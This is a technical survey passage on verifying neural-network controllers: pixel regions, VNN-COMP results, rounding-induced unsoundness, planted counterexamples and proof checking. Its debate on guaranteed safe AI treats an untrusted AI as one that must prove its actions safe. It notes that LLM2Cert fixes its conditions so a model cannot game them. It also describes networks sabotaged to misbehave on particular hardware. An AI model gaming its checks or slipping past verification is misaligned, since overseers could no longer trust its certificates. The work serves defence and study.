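The model can also include people. In the VerticalCAS benchmark, a network advises a pilot to climb or descend, and the pilot can choose among several accelerations. For one initial climb rate, Sasaki and colleagues report that CORA proved the aircraft safe if the pilot always chooses the middle acceleration, but found a violation with the same network if the pilot always chooses the acceleration that brings the aircraft closer together. A choice that seems harmless at one step can change the network's later advice, so even the second assumption doesn't cover every pilot. A full proof has to include every permitted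 sequence of choices.

The disturbance bounds for the remaining differences, such as a worn brake or an unexpected load, have to come from measurements and engineering knowledge. A system can also check these bounds while it runs by comparing each measured next state with the range the model allows. If a measurement falls outside that range by more than the sensor error, an assumption behind the certificate has failed, and the system can switch to a backup controller.

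## A controller that sees through a camera, and larger policies

The controllers so far received the state itself, perhaps with a bounded sensor error. A controller that works from a camera receives thousands of pixel values instead, and the next state becomes

x⁺ = D(x, π(o(x))),

where o is the function that turns the state of the scene into an image. To bound x⁺, the verifier has to bound o as well.

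A common shortcut is to leave o out and use a box of pixel values as the input region. Suppose a camera has a row of two pixels and faces an obstacle, which appears as a bright bar one pixel wide. The bar's position p lies between pixel 1 and pixel 2, and the two pixels share its light:

b₁ = 2 − p and b₂ = p − 1, with p between 1 and 2.

The controller brakes with strength b₁ + b₂, which must be at least 0.5. The strength is always exactly 1, so the controller is safe. But each pixel on its own ranges from 0 to 1, so the box of pixel values includes the black image b₁ = b₂ = 0, which a verifier would report as a counterexample. This verdict is correct for the box, although no working camera facing the obstacle would take such an image. If the verifier instead bounds both pixels by linear functions of p, p cancels and the bound is exactly 1.

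### From moving objects to the next state

Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025), in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, apply this idea to whole scenes. One of their test systems is Acrobot, an arm with two links that hangs from a fixed joint. The method works as follows:

1. Divide the scene into objects. Each object gets its own picture and a mask, which marks the pixels it covers. This has to happen only once per environment, whatever the controller.
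2. Write each object's movement as a function of the state. Acrobot's first link rotates by an angle θ₁. The second link rotates by θ₂ and also moves with the end of the first link, which is at (r cos θ₁, r sin θ₁) if that link is r pixels long.
3. For every pixel of every picture and mask, find a lower and an upper linear function of the movement. An earlier tool, DeepG, does this by sampling movements and then correcting the functions until they hold for the whole range.
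4. Put the scene back together. Where an object with mask value α covers the background, the pixel is (1 − α) · background + α · object. CROWN bounds these products.
5. Carry the pixel bounds through the controller to bound the action, and then through the dynamics to get a box of next states.
6. Use that box as the starting region for the next step.

The tests, all in simulation, covered CartPole and Pendulum as well as Acrobot. The controllers were six-layer networks trained by reinforcement learning on colour images of up to 100 × 100 pixels, or 30,000 input values. The method produced useful boxes several steps ahead. According to Estornell and colleagues, no earlier method could compute such a box for CartPole or Acrobot under these movements, even for one step.

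The boxes became looser with every step, most clearly for the angle of Acrobot's second link. On Acrobot, they were also looser for 100 × 100 images than for smaller ones. Each image size had its own controller, so the cause could be the larger images or the controllers' behaviour.

The next table gives the time needed to bound the image, in seconds.

| Image size in pixels | Pendulum | CartPole | Acrobot |
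|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 | 0.12 | 2.48 | 2.34 |
| 25 × 25 | 0.36 | 4.83 | 4.92 |
| 50 × 50 | 1.13 | 5.96 | 6.03 |
| 100 × 100 | 4.32 | 17.28 | 26.20 |

The largest images have 100 times as many pixels as the smallest and take 7 to 36 times as long. A large image is therefore manageable if only a few quantities determine how it changes.

These experiments compute reachable sets but don't check them against a safety condition. They use a modified version of CROWN without branch and bound. Estornell and colleagues expect that adding it would tighten the results.

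### Images outside the region

A slight turn of the camera can change every pixel in the image. If a sharp edge between black and white moves by one pixel, some pixels change by the full 255 brightness levels, while a typical robustness test allows a change of one level. A box of pixel values wide enough to include the moved edge would also include a huge number of meaningless images.

MetaRoom, a VNN-COMP benchmark with images of indoor scenes, shows how little real camera movement a pixel box may cover. According to Kaulen and colleagues, it computes the range of each pixel as the camera moves and tests whether a network still recognises the object. The camera moves by distances such as 0.00001 m, a hundredth of a millimetre, or turns by angles such as 0.00025 degrees. The movements are probably this small because each pixel has a separate range.

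A region described by movements fits real changes better, but it still covers only the changes that someone has included. Suppose the lamp in the two-pixel example dims to 40% of its brightness. The braking strength falls to 0.4, which is unsafe, and the proof over p doesn't cover this case. Adding brightness as a second parameter, ranging from 60% to 100%, would give a valid proof for that range. DeepG can handle changes in brightness and contrast, but Estornell and colleagues tested only movements.

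An unexpected object is harder to include. If a cardboard box blocks the camera's view of the obstacle, no value of p or the brightness produces the resulting image. The controller might still brake, but the certificate doesn't guarantee it, because the certificate covers only inputs in its region. Noise, blur and dirt on the lens can also take a real image outside the computed pixel bounds. Estornell and colleagues acknowledge that their method suits simulation and would need further guarantees to apply to a real camera.

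Another approach is to train a second network to generate the images. In LinearizeNN, the benchmark with the taxiing aircraft, a generator turns four numbers into a camera image and passes it to the controller. Two of the numbers are the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading error, and the other two represent variations in the surroundings. The verifier treats the generator and controller as one network with four inputs. This makes the proof much easier, but the proof covers only images the generator can produce. For example, it doesn't cover a wet taxiway if the generator can't produce images of wet tarmac.

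### The cost of many inputs

Game-playing policies often receive images of 84 × 84 pixels, or 7,056 inputs. Halving the range of every pixel once would produce 2⁷⁰⁵⁶ boxes, compared with four for Acrobot's two angles. An image controller therefore needs either a region with few parameters or a verifier that splits neurons instead of inputs.

Having many inputs makes verification harder even when the verifier splits neurons. If every pixel can change by up to ε, the pre-activation of a first-layer neuron can change by up to ε times the sum of its absolute weights. With 7,056 weights of average size 0.01 and ε = 1/255, this is about 0.28. With only five such weights, it would be about 0.0002. So with pixel inputs, more neurons can change sign within the region, and the verifier has to relax or split each one.

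### The largest networks in verification tests

Ladner and colleagues list the networks in VNN-COMP 2026, including these:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs that vary |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 |
| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 |
| Image generators (cGAN) | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 |
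| VGG-16 | 138 million | 1 to about 150,000 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The largest lattice networks have 67 million parameters but only two inputs, and most of their weights are zero. VGG-16, an image classifier, is the largest network in the competition, but its benchmark has only 18 properties. Some allow only one pixel to change and others allow every pixel to change, so proofs for VGG-16 vary widely in how much of the image they allow to change.

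The comparison of cutting planes gives clearer success rates for medium-sized image classifiers. At best, alpha-beta-CROWN proved 92% of the TinyImageNet properties that could be true, and 78% of those for CIFAR-100, whose networks have 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters. The benchmark's designers had removed the easiest cases, but they had also used CROWN's bounds in training, which makes a network easier to verify.

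Memory limits the size of these networks too. In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) ran CROWN on a network with one hidden layer and about a billion weights. This took 26.8 GB of memory on one graphics processor, or 13.5 GB on each when split across two. The experiment measured memory use and did not prove a safety property.

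Dividing the calculation in this way loosened the bounds in deeper networks, because the program used interval bounds inside the divided parts. With six layers, one output bound was looser by 792. A second method divided only the stored weights. It gave exactly the same bounds as a single processor and reduced peak memory by 34 to 39% on wide networks. Vorobyov and Ilyushin used it to complete a proof for a CIFAR-100 network. But branch and bound also has to store the α slopes, which took more memory than the weights.

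The transformers in these tests, the type of network behind current language models, are still small. The two in the competition have two or three layers and classify 60% and 62% of ordinary test images correctly. The verifier must prove that the classification stays correct when every pixel changes by at most 1/255. On similar small vision transformers, alpha-beta-CROWN proved 61% of the properties even with clipping. The competition's designers had removed images that CROWN could easily verify and images on which an attack succeeded, so such rates are not the share of all images that a verifier could certify.

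### Why attention and memory loosen bounds

A transformer processes a sequence of items, such as words or patches of an image. In its attention layers, each item collects information from the others. The layer computes a score for every pair of items, turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and uses them to average the items' values. The step from scores to weights is called softmax:

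pᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(sₙ)).

Suppose two items have values 1 and 3, and each score lies between −1 and 1. Each weight then lies between 0.12 and 0.88. Bounding the weights separately doesn't account for the fact that they add up to 1, so it puts the average p₁ + 3p₂ between 0.48 and 3.52, even though an average of 1 and 3 must lie between 1 and 3. The true range is 1.24 to 2.76.

*Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) shows how to find this range exactly when the values are fixed. The average is smallest when every score is at one of its limits, with high scores for small values and low scores for large ones. After sorting the values, the program only has to find where to switch from high scores to low ones. For n items, this leaves about n candidates instead of 2ⁿ. The method proved more properties on small image classifiers with attention, often with a fraction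 of the computation required by α-CROWN or branch and bound.

No sound method can give tighter bounds from the range of each score alone. But in a real transformer, the scores depend on one another and on the values, because they all come from the same input. Using these dependencies could tighten the bounds further.

The scores also loosen the bounds. Each is a sum of products of two quantities that both depend on the input. If both factors equal x, with x between −1 and 1, their product x² lies between 0 and 1, but a verifier that treats the factors as independent gets a range from −1 to 1. After softmax, the layer multiplies uncertain weights by uncertain values, and the next layer starts with the resulting loose bounds. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) describes transformer verification as still at a very early stage.

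A single camera image doesn't show how fast things are moving, so a controller may need information from earlier images. A recurrent network keeps this information in a hidden state, a list of numbers that it updates at every step and uses as an additional input.

Suppose the hidden state contains a robot's last two distance readings, each between 0.5 and 2 m, and the robot moves at most 0.1 m per step, so real readings differ by at most 0.1 m. A box that bounds each reading separately also allows a difference of 1.5 m, so the verifier has to cover speeds the robot can't reach. Marzari and colleagues point out that such impossible hidden states can cause false counterexamples or overly cautious bounds. In this example, an extra constraint on the difference would solve the problem, but in a trained network nobody knows in advance which hidden states can occur.

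A transformer policy can take a history of varying length as input instead of keeping a hidden state. Certifying one of its decisions then requires covering every relevant history, as well as handling softmax and attention. Marzari and colleagues list this as an open problem.

### Language-model agents

A language-model agent is a language model that can take actions, such as running programs or sending messages. These models are far larger than the networks in the transformer benchmark. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters, more than five million times as many as the larger of the two vision transformers.

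The input region is also harder to define. A web page of 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words), each from a vocabulary of 100,000, can contain any of 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ texts. Texts with the same meaning do not differ by a small numerical change, and adding a single "not" can reverse an instruction.

There appears to be no sound certificate for how a current language-model agent behaves over a broad range of inputs. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) comes closest, by bounding the probability that a model's response to one given prompt satisfies a property. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so a program can explore the possible responses as a tree. If the responses found so far that satisfy the property have a total probability of 0.6, and those that violate it have 0.1, the true probability of satisfying it lies between 0.6 and 0.9. Exploring more of the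 tree narrows the range.

Wadhwa and colleagues tested five language models on three safety tasks. Their method certified prompts as risky in up to 7.6 times as many cases as a sampling-based verifier did, and it ran the model fewer times. The bounds are sound, but changing one word of a prompt requires a new calculation. The method can also give guarantees for a distribution of prompts, but these are statistical.

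Other work verifies smaller components around a language model. In the competition's safeNLP benchmark, a language model turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and a network with about 4,000 parameters classifies them. One task is to recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot. The verifier checks a box containing the numbers for several rewordings of the same question. The proof covers the small classifier but not the language model, and another rewording may fall outside the box. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) likewise certifies the ordinary computations around a language model and explicitly leaves out the model.

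### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) makes the case for proofs of this general kind for much more capable systems. The proposal has three parts: a world model that describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the AI meets the specification in that model. A next-state certificate has the same structure, with the dynamics D as the world model and a safety condition as the specification.

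Large networks are hard to verify. Supporters reply that nobody has to verify the large model directly. Some of them have since stressed that an untrusted AI could write a program or a small control policy and supply a proof that it is safe. A simple, trusted program would check the proof, and the system would not act without a valid one.

*LLM2Cert* (2026) is a small example of this division of work. A language model proposes a certificate, and a logic solver or the proof checker Lean tests every condition the certificate has to meet. The conditions stay fixed while the program searches for proofs, so the language model can't make its task easier by changing them. If the checkers are sound, a wrong proposal wastes time but can't produce a false certificate.

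Critics doubt that this would be competitive, because a policy simple enough to verify may be much less capable than the model that wrote it. Developers who skip the proof could then offer a better product. Supporters answer that an AI that can't prove its actions safe shouldn't act in a dangerous setting. This supports requiring proofs, but it doesn't show that developers would accept the loss of capability.

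The deeper objection is that a safety specification may have to cover more than the program's own outputs. A programmer can prove that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions, because this condition refers only to those outputs. But a program could also send a series of requests, each harmless in itself, that together trigger an unknown fault in a database on another computer. Ruling this out would require a model of every system the program might contact, including faults that nobody has discovered. Proving that a new DNA sequence can't harm people would be harder still, since it would require a model of human biology.

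Supporters reply that engineers can design systems to be provably safe instead of trying to verify existing ones. They could start with the software and hardware that an AI might attack, for example by proving that a device never reveals its secret keys. Physics and engineering already have precise models, and a proof can allow for uncertainty by using ranges that contain the true behaviour.

Critics answer that engineering models are approximations for particular conditions, which an adversary may be able to change. For example, a proof that nobody can pick a certain mechanical lock needs a definition of picking, and a burglar may use a tool that the definition leaves out. An AI could also cause harm through systems that nobody has secured. Supporters accept that the transition would be dangerous, and that models of a machine must include ways an attacker could break their assumptions.

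The critics have the stronger case about proving that a general-purpose agent will cause no harm. Successful proofs for controllers use a safety condition on a few measurable quantities, such as distance and speed, and nobody has a comparable condition for everything an agent might do. For tasks with a limited set of actions and a safety condition that people can write down, the supporters are more convincing. For example, a proof that a pump never exceeds a safe pressure is useful even if a much larger, unverified model designed its controller.

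## When the computed bound is wrong

The soundness proof for CROWN assumes that the computer calculates with exact real numbers and that the program follows the proof's steps. In practice, computers round most results, and verifiers, like other large programs, have bugs. Either problem can make a verifier report SAFE for an unsafe policy.

### What rounding does

Neural networks often run in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, which keeps 24 binary digits of each number, or about seven decimal digits. This is enough to store every whole number up to 2²⁴ = 16,777,216. The next number it can store is 2²⁴ + 2, so the computer rounds 2²⁴ + 1 back to 2²⁴. As a result,

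(2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴ = 0, but (2²⁴ − 2²⁴) + 1 = 1.

Both expressions equal 1 in exact arithmetic. They also give 1 in 64-bit arithmetic, which keeps 53 binary digits, but the same problem appears there at 2⁵³, or about 9 × 10¹⁵.

Rounding can make the verifier's lower bound too high. For example, 2²⁴ − (2²⁴ + 1) is exactly −1, but 32-bit floating-point arithmetic gives 0. If a lower bound were computed this way, the verifier would wrongly report that the output is never negative.

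Rounding can also affect the deployed policy, even if the verifier makes no error. Suppose the robot's network scores driving forward at 3 and turning left at 3 + 10⁻⁸. A proof that left scores higher is correct in exact arithmetic, but in 32-bit floating point both scores round to 3, and the robot can drive forward as a result of the tie.

The order of summation matters because it differs between machines. A single processor thread usually adds from left to right, while a graphics processor splits a long sum among many threads and then combines the partial sums. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) lists other factors that can change the order, including the software library, memory size and the number of inputs the network processes at once. On some systems the order varies from run to run, so the same input can give different outputs.

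### The exact network and the deployed one

An attacker can exploit these errors. In 2021, Jia and Rinard described attacks on verified networks through floating-point error. According to Szász and colleagues, those attacks work only if the verifier and the deployed network use different precision. Also in 2021, Zombori and colleagues designed a network that causes numerical errors inside the verifier, mainly in tools that rely on an optimisation solver. When Szász and colleagues repeated this test, the network misled three such tools but not β-CROWN in 64 bits or GCP-CROWN. Alpha-beta-CROWN can use a mixed integer programming solver for small networks, and that option could still have this weakness.

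Szász and colleagues distinguish two kinds of soundness. A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds hold for the exact network, even though the verifier rounds its own calculations. It is practically sound if its bounds hold for every output the deployed network can produce. They prove that theoretical soundness doesn't imply practical soundness, even for a simple sum of known constants.

Even if a verifier rounds every lower limit down and every upper limit up (outward rounding), its interval can exclude the machine's output when the two add numbers in different orders. For example, a verifier working in single precision can add 2²⁴, 1 and −2²⁴ as (2²⁴ − 2²⁴) + 1. No step needs rounding, so it gets the interval [1, 1], which is correct for the exact sum. But a machine that calculates (2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴ rounds the first sum to 2²⁴ and outputs 0. If the verifier also uses this order, outward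 rounding puts the first sum between 2²⁴ and 2²⁴ + 2, and the final interval is [0, 2], which contains both possible outputs.

A verifier could therefore get a practically sound lower bound by using the summation order that gives the lowest deployed output, but that order is difficult to find. Szász and colleagues show that sorting the terms by size doesn't always work, and they suspect that the general problem is NP-hard. CROWN has the same difficulty because its calculation reduces to interval arithmetic for a sum of constants.

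One test of verifiers used a classifier of handwritten digits that had been altered so that its behaviour depended on the computing environment. It classified 98.11% of the test images correctly in some environments and 0.11% in others. Two versions were sensitive to the precision of the arithmetic and three to the order of summation. One of those three, running in PyTorch on a graphics processor, classified 0.11% of the images correctly when it processed them one at a time and 98.11% when it processed them ten at a time.

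A practically sound verifier should never have certified any of these networks as robust. The table gives the results on the first 100 test images.

| Verifiers | Precision | Order, easy to detect | Order, harder | Order, hardest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN, MN-BaB, MIPVerify | missed | detected | missed | missed |
| DeepPoly, RefinePoly, DeepZ, RefineZono | missed | detected | detected | missed |

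β-CROWN gave the same results in 32 and 64 bits and on both kinds of processor. The hardest network did not misbehave in any of the eight environments tested, but it would do so under other possible orders of summation, so a practically sound verifier would have to reject it too.

These networks were deliberately sabotaged, so the experiment doesn't show that an ordinary policy would fail so badly. In networks trained in the usual way, rounding mostly matters close to the threshold, as with the VNN-COMP counterexamples that disappeared on different hardware. But the result matters to anyone who receives a policy from a supplier they don't fully trust, because the policy can behave harmfully on the actual machine even if the certificate for the exact network is correct.

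### Allowing for rounding errors

Outward rounding protects the verifier's own calculation. PyRAT's developers claim floating-point soundness. In the 2025 competition report by Kaulen and colleagues, this claim was unrestricted, and PyRAT ran on CPUs. In the 2026 report by Ladner and colleagues, PyRAT ran on a machine with a GPU, but its developers claimed floating-point soundness only for CPUs. The alpha-beta-CROWN team states that its tool runs in 32-bit or 64-bit precision, but the team does not claim floating-point soundness.

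Running the verifier in 64 bits instead of 32 makes each of its rounding errors about 500 million times smaller. A wrong verdict becomes much less likely, but the bound still isn't guaranteed to be sound, and the run takes more memory and time. It also doesn't account for rounding in a policy that runs in 32 bits.

A safety reserve can cover the policy's errors. Instead of proving that the margin is at least zero, the user proves that it is at least some small positive number r. A standard result from numerical analysis helps to choose r. If a neuron adds up n weighted inputs t₁, …, tₙ, its rounding error is at most about

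n · u · (|t₁| + … + |tₙ|),

where u is 2⁻²⁴, or 6 × 10⁻⁸, for 32-bit arithmetic. This holds for every order of summation, so nobody has to find the worst one.

If a neuron has 64 inputs and the absolute values of its weighted inputs add up to at most 10, its rounding error is at most about 4 × 10⁻⁵. ReLU doesn't increase this error, but the next layer multiplies it by its weights. If the absolute weights for one output add up to 6, the error from 64 such neurons can reach 2.4 × 10⁻⁴, plus perhaps another 4 × 10⁻⁵ from the output's own rounding. A reserve of 0.001 would be enough for this policy, which is one millimetre if the margin is a distance in metres.

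The reserve has to match the precision of the deployed policy. In 16-bit arithmetic, the same neuron could be off by 0.3. Some graphics processors also shorten numbers inside matrix products to save time, so a policy that nominally runs in 32 bits may be less precise than that.

Calculating the reserve from the actual weights is safer than using a fixed value. For the sum of 2²⁴, 1 and −2²⁴, the formula allows an error of about 6, which covers the real error of 1, while a fixed reserve of 0.001 would be too small.

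Another option is to restrict how the policy runs. Szász and colleagues note that bound propagation is practically sound if the machine always adds in the same order and the verifier uses the same order, precision and rounding rules. This is realistic for a small policy on a simple single-threaded controller. They also mention fixed-point arithmetic, which represents numbers as scaled integers. Integer addition gives the same result in any order as long as no sum exceeds the available range.

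### Wrong answers in the competitions

Programming errors can be much larger than rounding errors, so a small reserve does not cover them. Results from the yearly competition give some indication of how often tools return wrong answers. The table shows the number of incorrect results in the main track, as reported by Kaulen and colleagues and Ladner and colleagues. There are two counts for 2025 because that year had two rankings, the first without a tolerance for counterexamples and the second with one.

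| Tool | 2025, exact | 2025, with tolerance | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 | 2 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 | 94 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 | 1 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 | 58 |
| Alpha-beta-CROWN | 0 | 0 | 1 |

These numbers include both false proofs and cases where a tool reported a violation without a valid counterexample. The one entry for alpha-beta-CROWN in 2026 could be either. Agate, a new tool in 2026, had 955 incorrect results. Its developer attributes its poor performance partly to a last-minute bug that damaged the counterexamples it had found.

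The two years are also hard to compare because the rules and benchmarks changed. NeuralSAT's entry lists the same version of its code in both years, so the rise from 5 to 94 probably doesn't mean the tool got worse.

Vibecheck, another new tool, had no incorrect results in 2026 and finished second. A team at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming assistant.

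A clean record is weaker evidence than it seems, because the organisers usually notice a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. In 2023, the verifier Marabou reported proving every property in a benchmark of vision transformers. No other tool found a counterexample to any of these properties, and the proofs were found to be unsound only later.

### Networks with hidden counterexamples

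In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) tested verifiers without relying on other tools. (This is a different Zhou from the one who led *Clip-and-Verify*.) They trained small networks to violate a robustness property at a known input that is hard for verifiers to find. If a verifier reports a proof of such a property, it must be wrong.

The networks sort random points into two classes. For half of the points, the testers choose a counterexample close to a corner of the input box. Training then pursues two conflicting goals:

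- At the chosen input, the wrong class should win by a small margin.
- Everywhere else in the box, the correct class should win, so that a search finds no violation.

For the second goal, the training program repeatedly searches for violations and trains the network to remove them. It keeps the results of the last 300 rounds because removing one violation could otherwise bring back an earlier one.

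After training, Zhou and colleagues ran much stronger searches, including gradient descent with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each, and discarded every counterexample these searches found. This left 206 of the 260 counterexamples they had planted in 26 networks. In the two networks they examined more closely, the remaining counterexamples were on average less than 0.001 from inputs the network classified correctly. The benchmark also includes properties without a planted counterexample, so a developer can't assume that every property is false.

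They tested alpha-beta-CROWN, NeuralSAT, PyRAT and two versions of Marabou, with a limit of 100 seconds per property. Three of the tools reported false proofs:

| Tool | Type of network | False proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha-beta-CROWN, splitting neurons | two with average pooling | 10 of 10 |
| Alpha-beta-CROWN, splitting inputs | the same two | 7 of 10 |
| NeuralSAT, splitting neurons | the same two | 10 of 10 |
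| NeuralSAT, splitting inputs | the same two | 4 of 10 |
| Marabou, 2023 version | one with tanh | 10 of 10 |
| Marabou, 2023 version | two vision transformers | 19 of 20 |

Average pooling replaces each small window of an image with its average, then moves the window by a number of pixels called the stride. The library auto_LiRPA treated the stride as always equal to the window's width, so it computed incorrect bounds, without warning, whenever the two differed. Its developers have since fixed the fault, and both alpha-beta-CROWN and NeuralSAT now include the fix. Marabou's developers suspect a problem in how their tool works with an external solver, but the exact cause remains unknown.

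Alpha-beta-CROWN and NeuralSAT produced the same error because both use auto_LiRPA. Agreement between tools that share a library is weaker evidence than it looks. A verifier with its own bounding code would provide an independent check.

The results are more reassuring for simple policies. The benchmark has 137 hidden counterexamples in fully connected and convolutional ReLU networks without pooling, and no tool reported a false proof for any of them. But a timeout also counts as a pass, and many of the passes may be timeouts. On similar properties without a planted counterexample, alpha-beta-CROWN with neuron splitting proved 45% of cases for networks with one convolutional layer and 17.5% for those with three.

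Users can run a similar test on their own policy. They evaluate the policy at one input in the region, set the threshold slightly above the resulting output, and turn off the search for counterexamples. A sound verifier can't prove that the output stays above this threshold throughout the region, because it falls below the threshold at the chosen input. If the verifier reports SAFE, either the program or the specification has a fault.

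A broader test compares the computed bounds on individual neurons with their values in actual runs. A single value outside its bounds reveals a fault, even if the final verdict is right. According to Ladner and colleagues, the tool ACT has this check built in. The check might have exposed the pooling error much earlier.

### Checking the answer instead of the program

Anyone rerunning a counterexample should use the deployed software and hardware. The 2026 competition checked every counterexample with a fixed version of one program, ONNX Runtime. As Ladner and colleagues acknowledge, this makes the results reproducible but can't settle borderline cases for other software. If a counterexample violates the safety property in the verifier but not on the robot, its safety margin is probably close to zero, and the user shouldn't treat the policy as safe.

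No single input can confirm a SAFE verdict, but the verifier could supply a proof for a smaller program to check. For the example policy, the proof that the command is at least 0.2 consists of the two slopes α₁ = α₂ = ½. The checker confirms that both are between 0 and 1 and substitutes them into the linear bound, which gives exactly 0.2. This check doesn't depend on how the verifier found the slopes, so errors in most of the verifier's code can't cause a false certificate. For branch and bound, the proof must also list all the pieces and their multipliers, and the checker must confirm that the pieces cover the region. A proof with hundreds of millions of pieces would be enormous.

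VNN-COMP's organisers want to eventually require proofs for SAFE verdicts. Zhou and colleagues point out that existing proof-producing systems each work with only one particular verifier.

TorchLean has a checker for CROWN-style bounds, written in the proof assistant Lean. Its *α/β-CROWN certificate step function (graph dialect)* takes a certificate that may mark each ReLU as on, off or undecided. The documentation calls these marks β, but they are neuron states, not multipliers. The checker compares each mark with the neuron's interval bounds. If an on or off mark agrees with the bounds, the checker uses the exact rule for that neuron, with slope 1 for on and 0 for off. For undecided neurons, it uses CROWN's usual relaxation.

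The checker establishes that a step of the bound calculation follows valid rules, assuming that the interval bounds are correct. It doesn't formalise the branch-and-bound search, so on its own it doesn't show that the cases of a split cover the whole region. If it runs on floating-point numbers, rounding can again cause errors.

The documentation gives no running times, but comparing a mark with two limits takes almost no computation. Lost precision may be a bigger problem, because loose interval bounds in deeper layers can prevent the checker from using the exact rule for a neuron that is always on.

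Checking an ordinary proof requires knowing the policy's weights, which its owner may want to keep secret. *Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with PANDA, a system that uses zero-knowledge proofs. These are cryptographic proofs that show a statement is true without revealing why.

The procedure has four steps:

1. The owner publishes a commitment to the weights. This is a kind of digital seal, which hides the weights but prevents the owner from exchanging them later.
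2. Both sides agree on the network's architecture, the input region and the property.
3. The owner runs CROWN privately and produces a proof that its bounds are valid for the sealed weights. The proof doesn't have to repeat the search for the best lines. For each activation function, it only has to show that four inequalities hold.
4. The other side checks the proof without seeing the weights.

For a network with 2.9 million parameters, producing the proof took five minutes and checking it took ten seconds. Zhong and colleagues report that an earlier system for a related property could handle only networks with about 100 parameters.

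PANDA can't prove more than the underlying CROWN calculation. For example, with slopes of 0 or 1, it couldn't prove that the example policy's command is never negative. PANDA also requires the property to be a list of linear conditions that must all hold. "Left must win" has this form, but "forward must not win" is an OR condition and would need extra layers in the network.

The cryptography is secure only if nobody has enough computing power to forge a proof. It also works with whole numbers, so PANDA multiplies every value by a scaling factor and rounds it. With a factor of 1,000, for example, a weight of 0.2 becomes 200 and 0.0004 becomes 0. The proof therefore applies to a rounded version of the network. To extend it to a policy that runs in floating-point arithmetic, someone has to bound the difference between the two versions and include that bound in the safety reserve. The user also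 needs evidence that the policy on the robot has the same weights as the sealed one.
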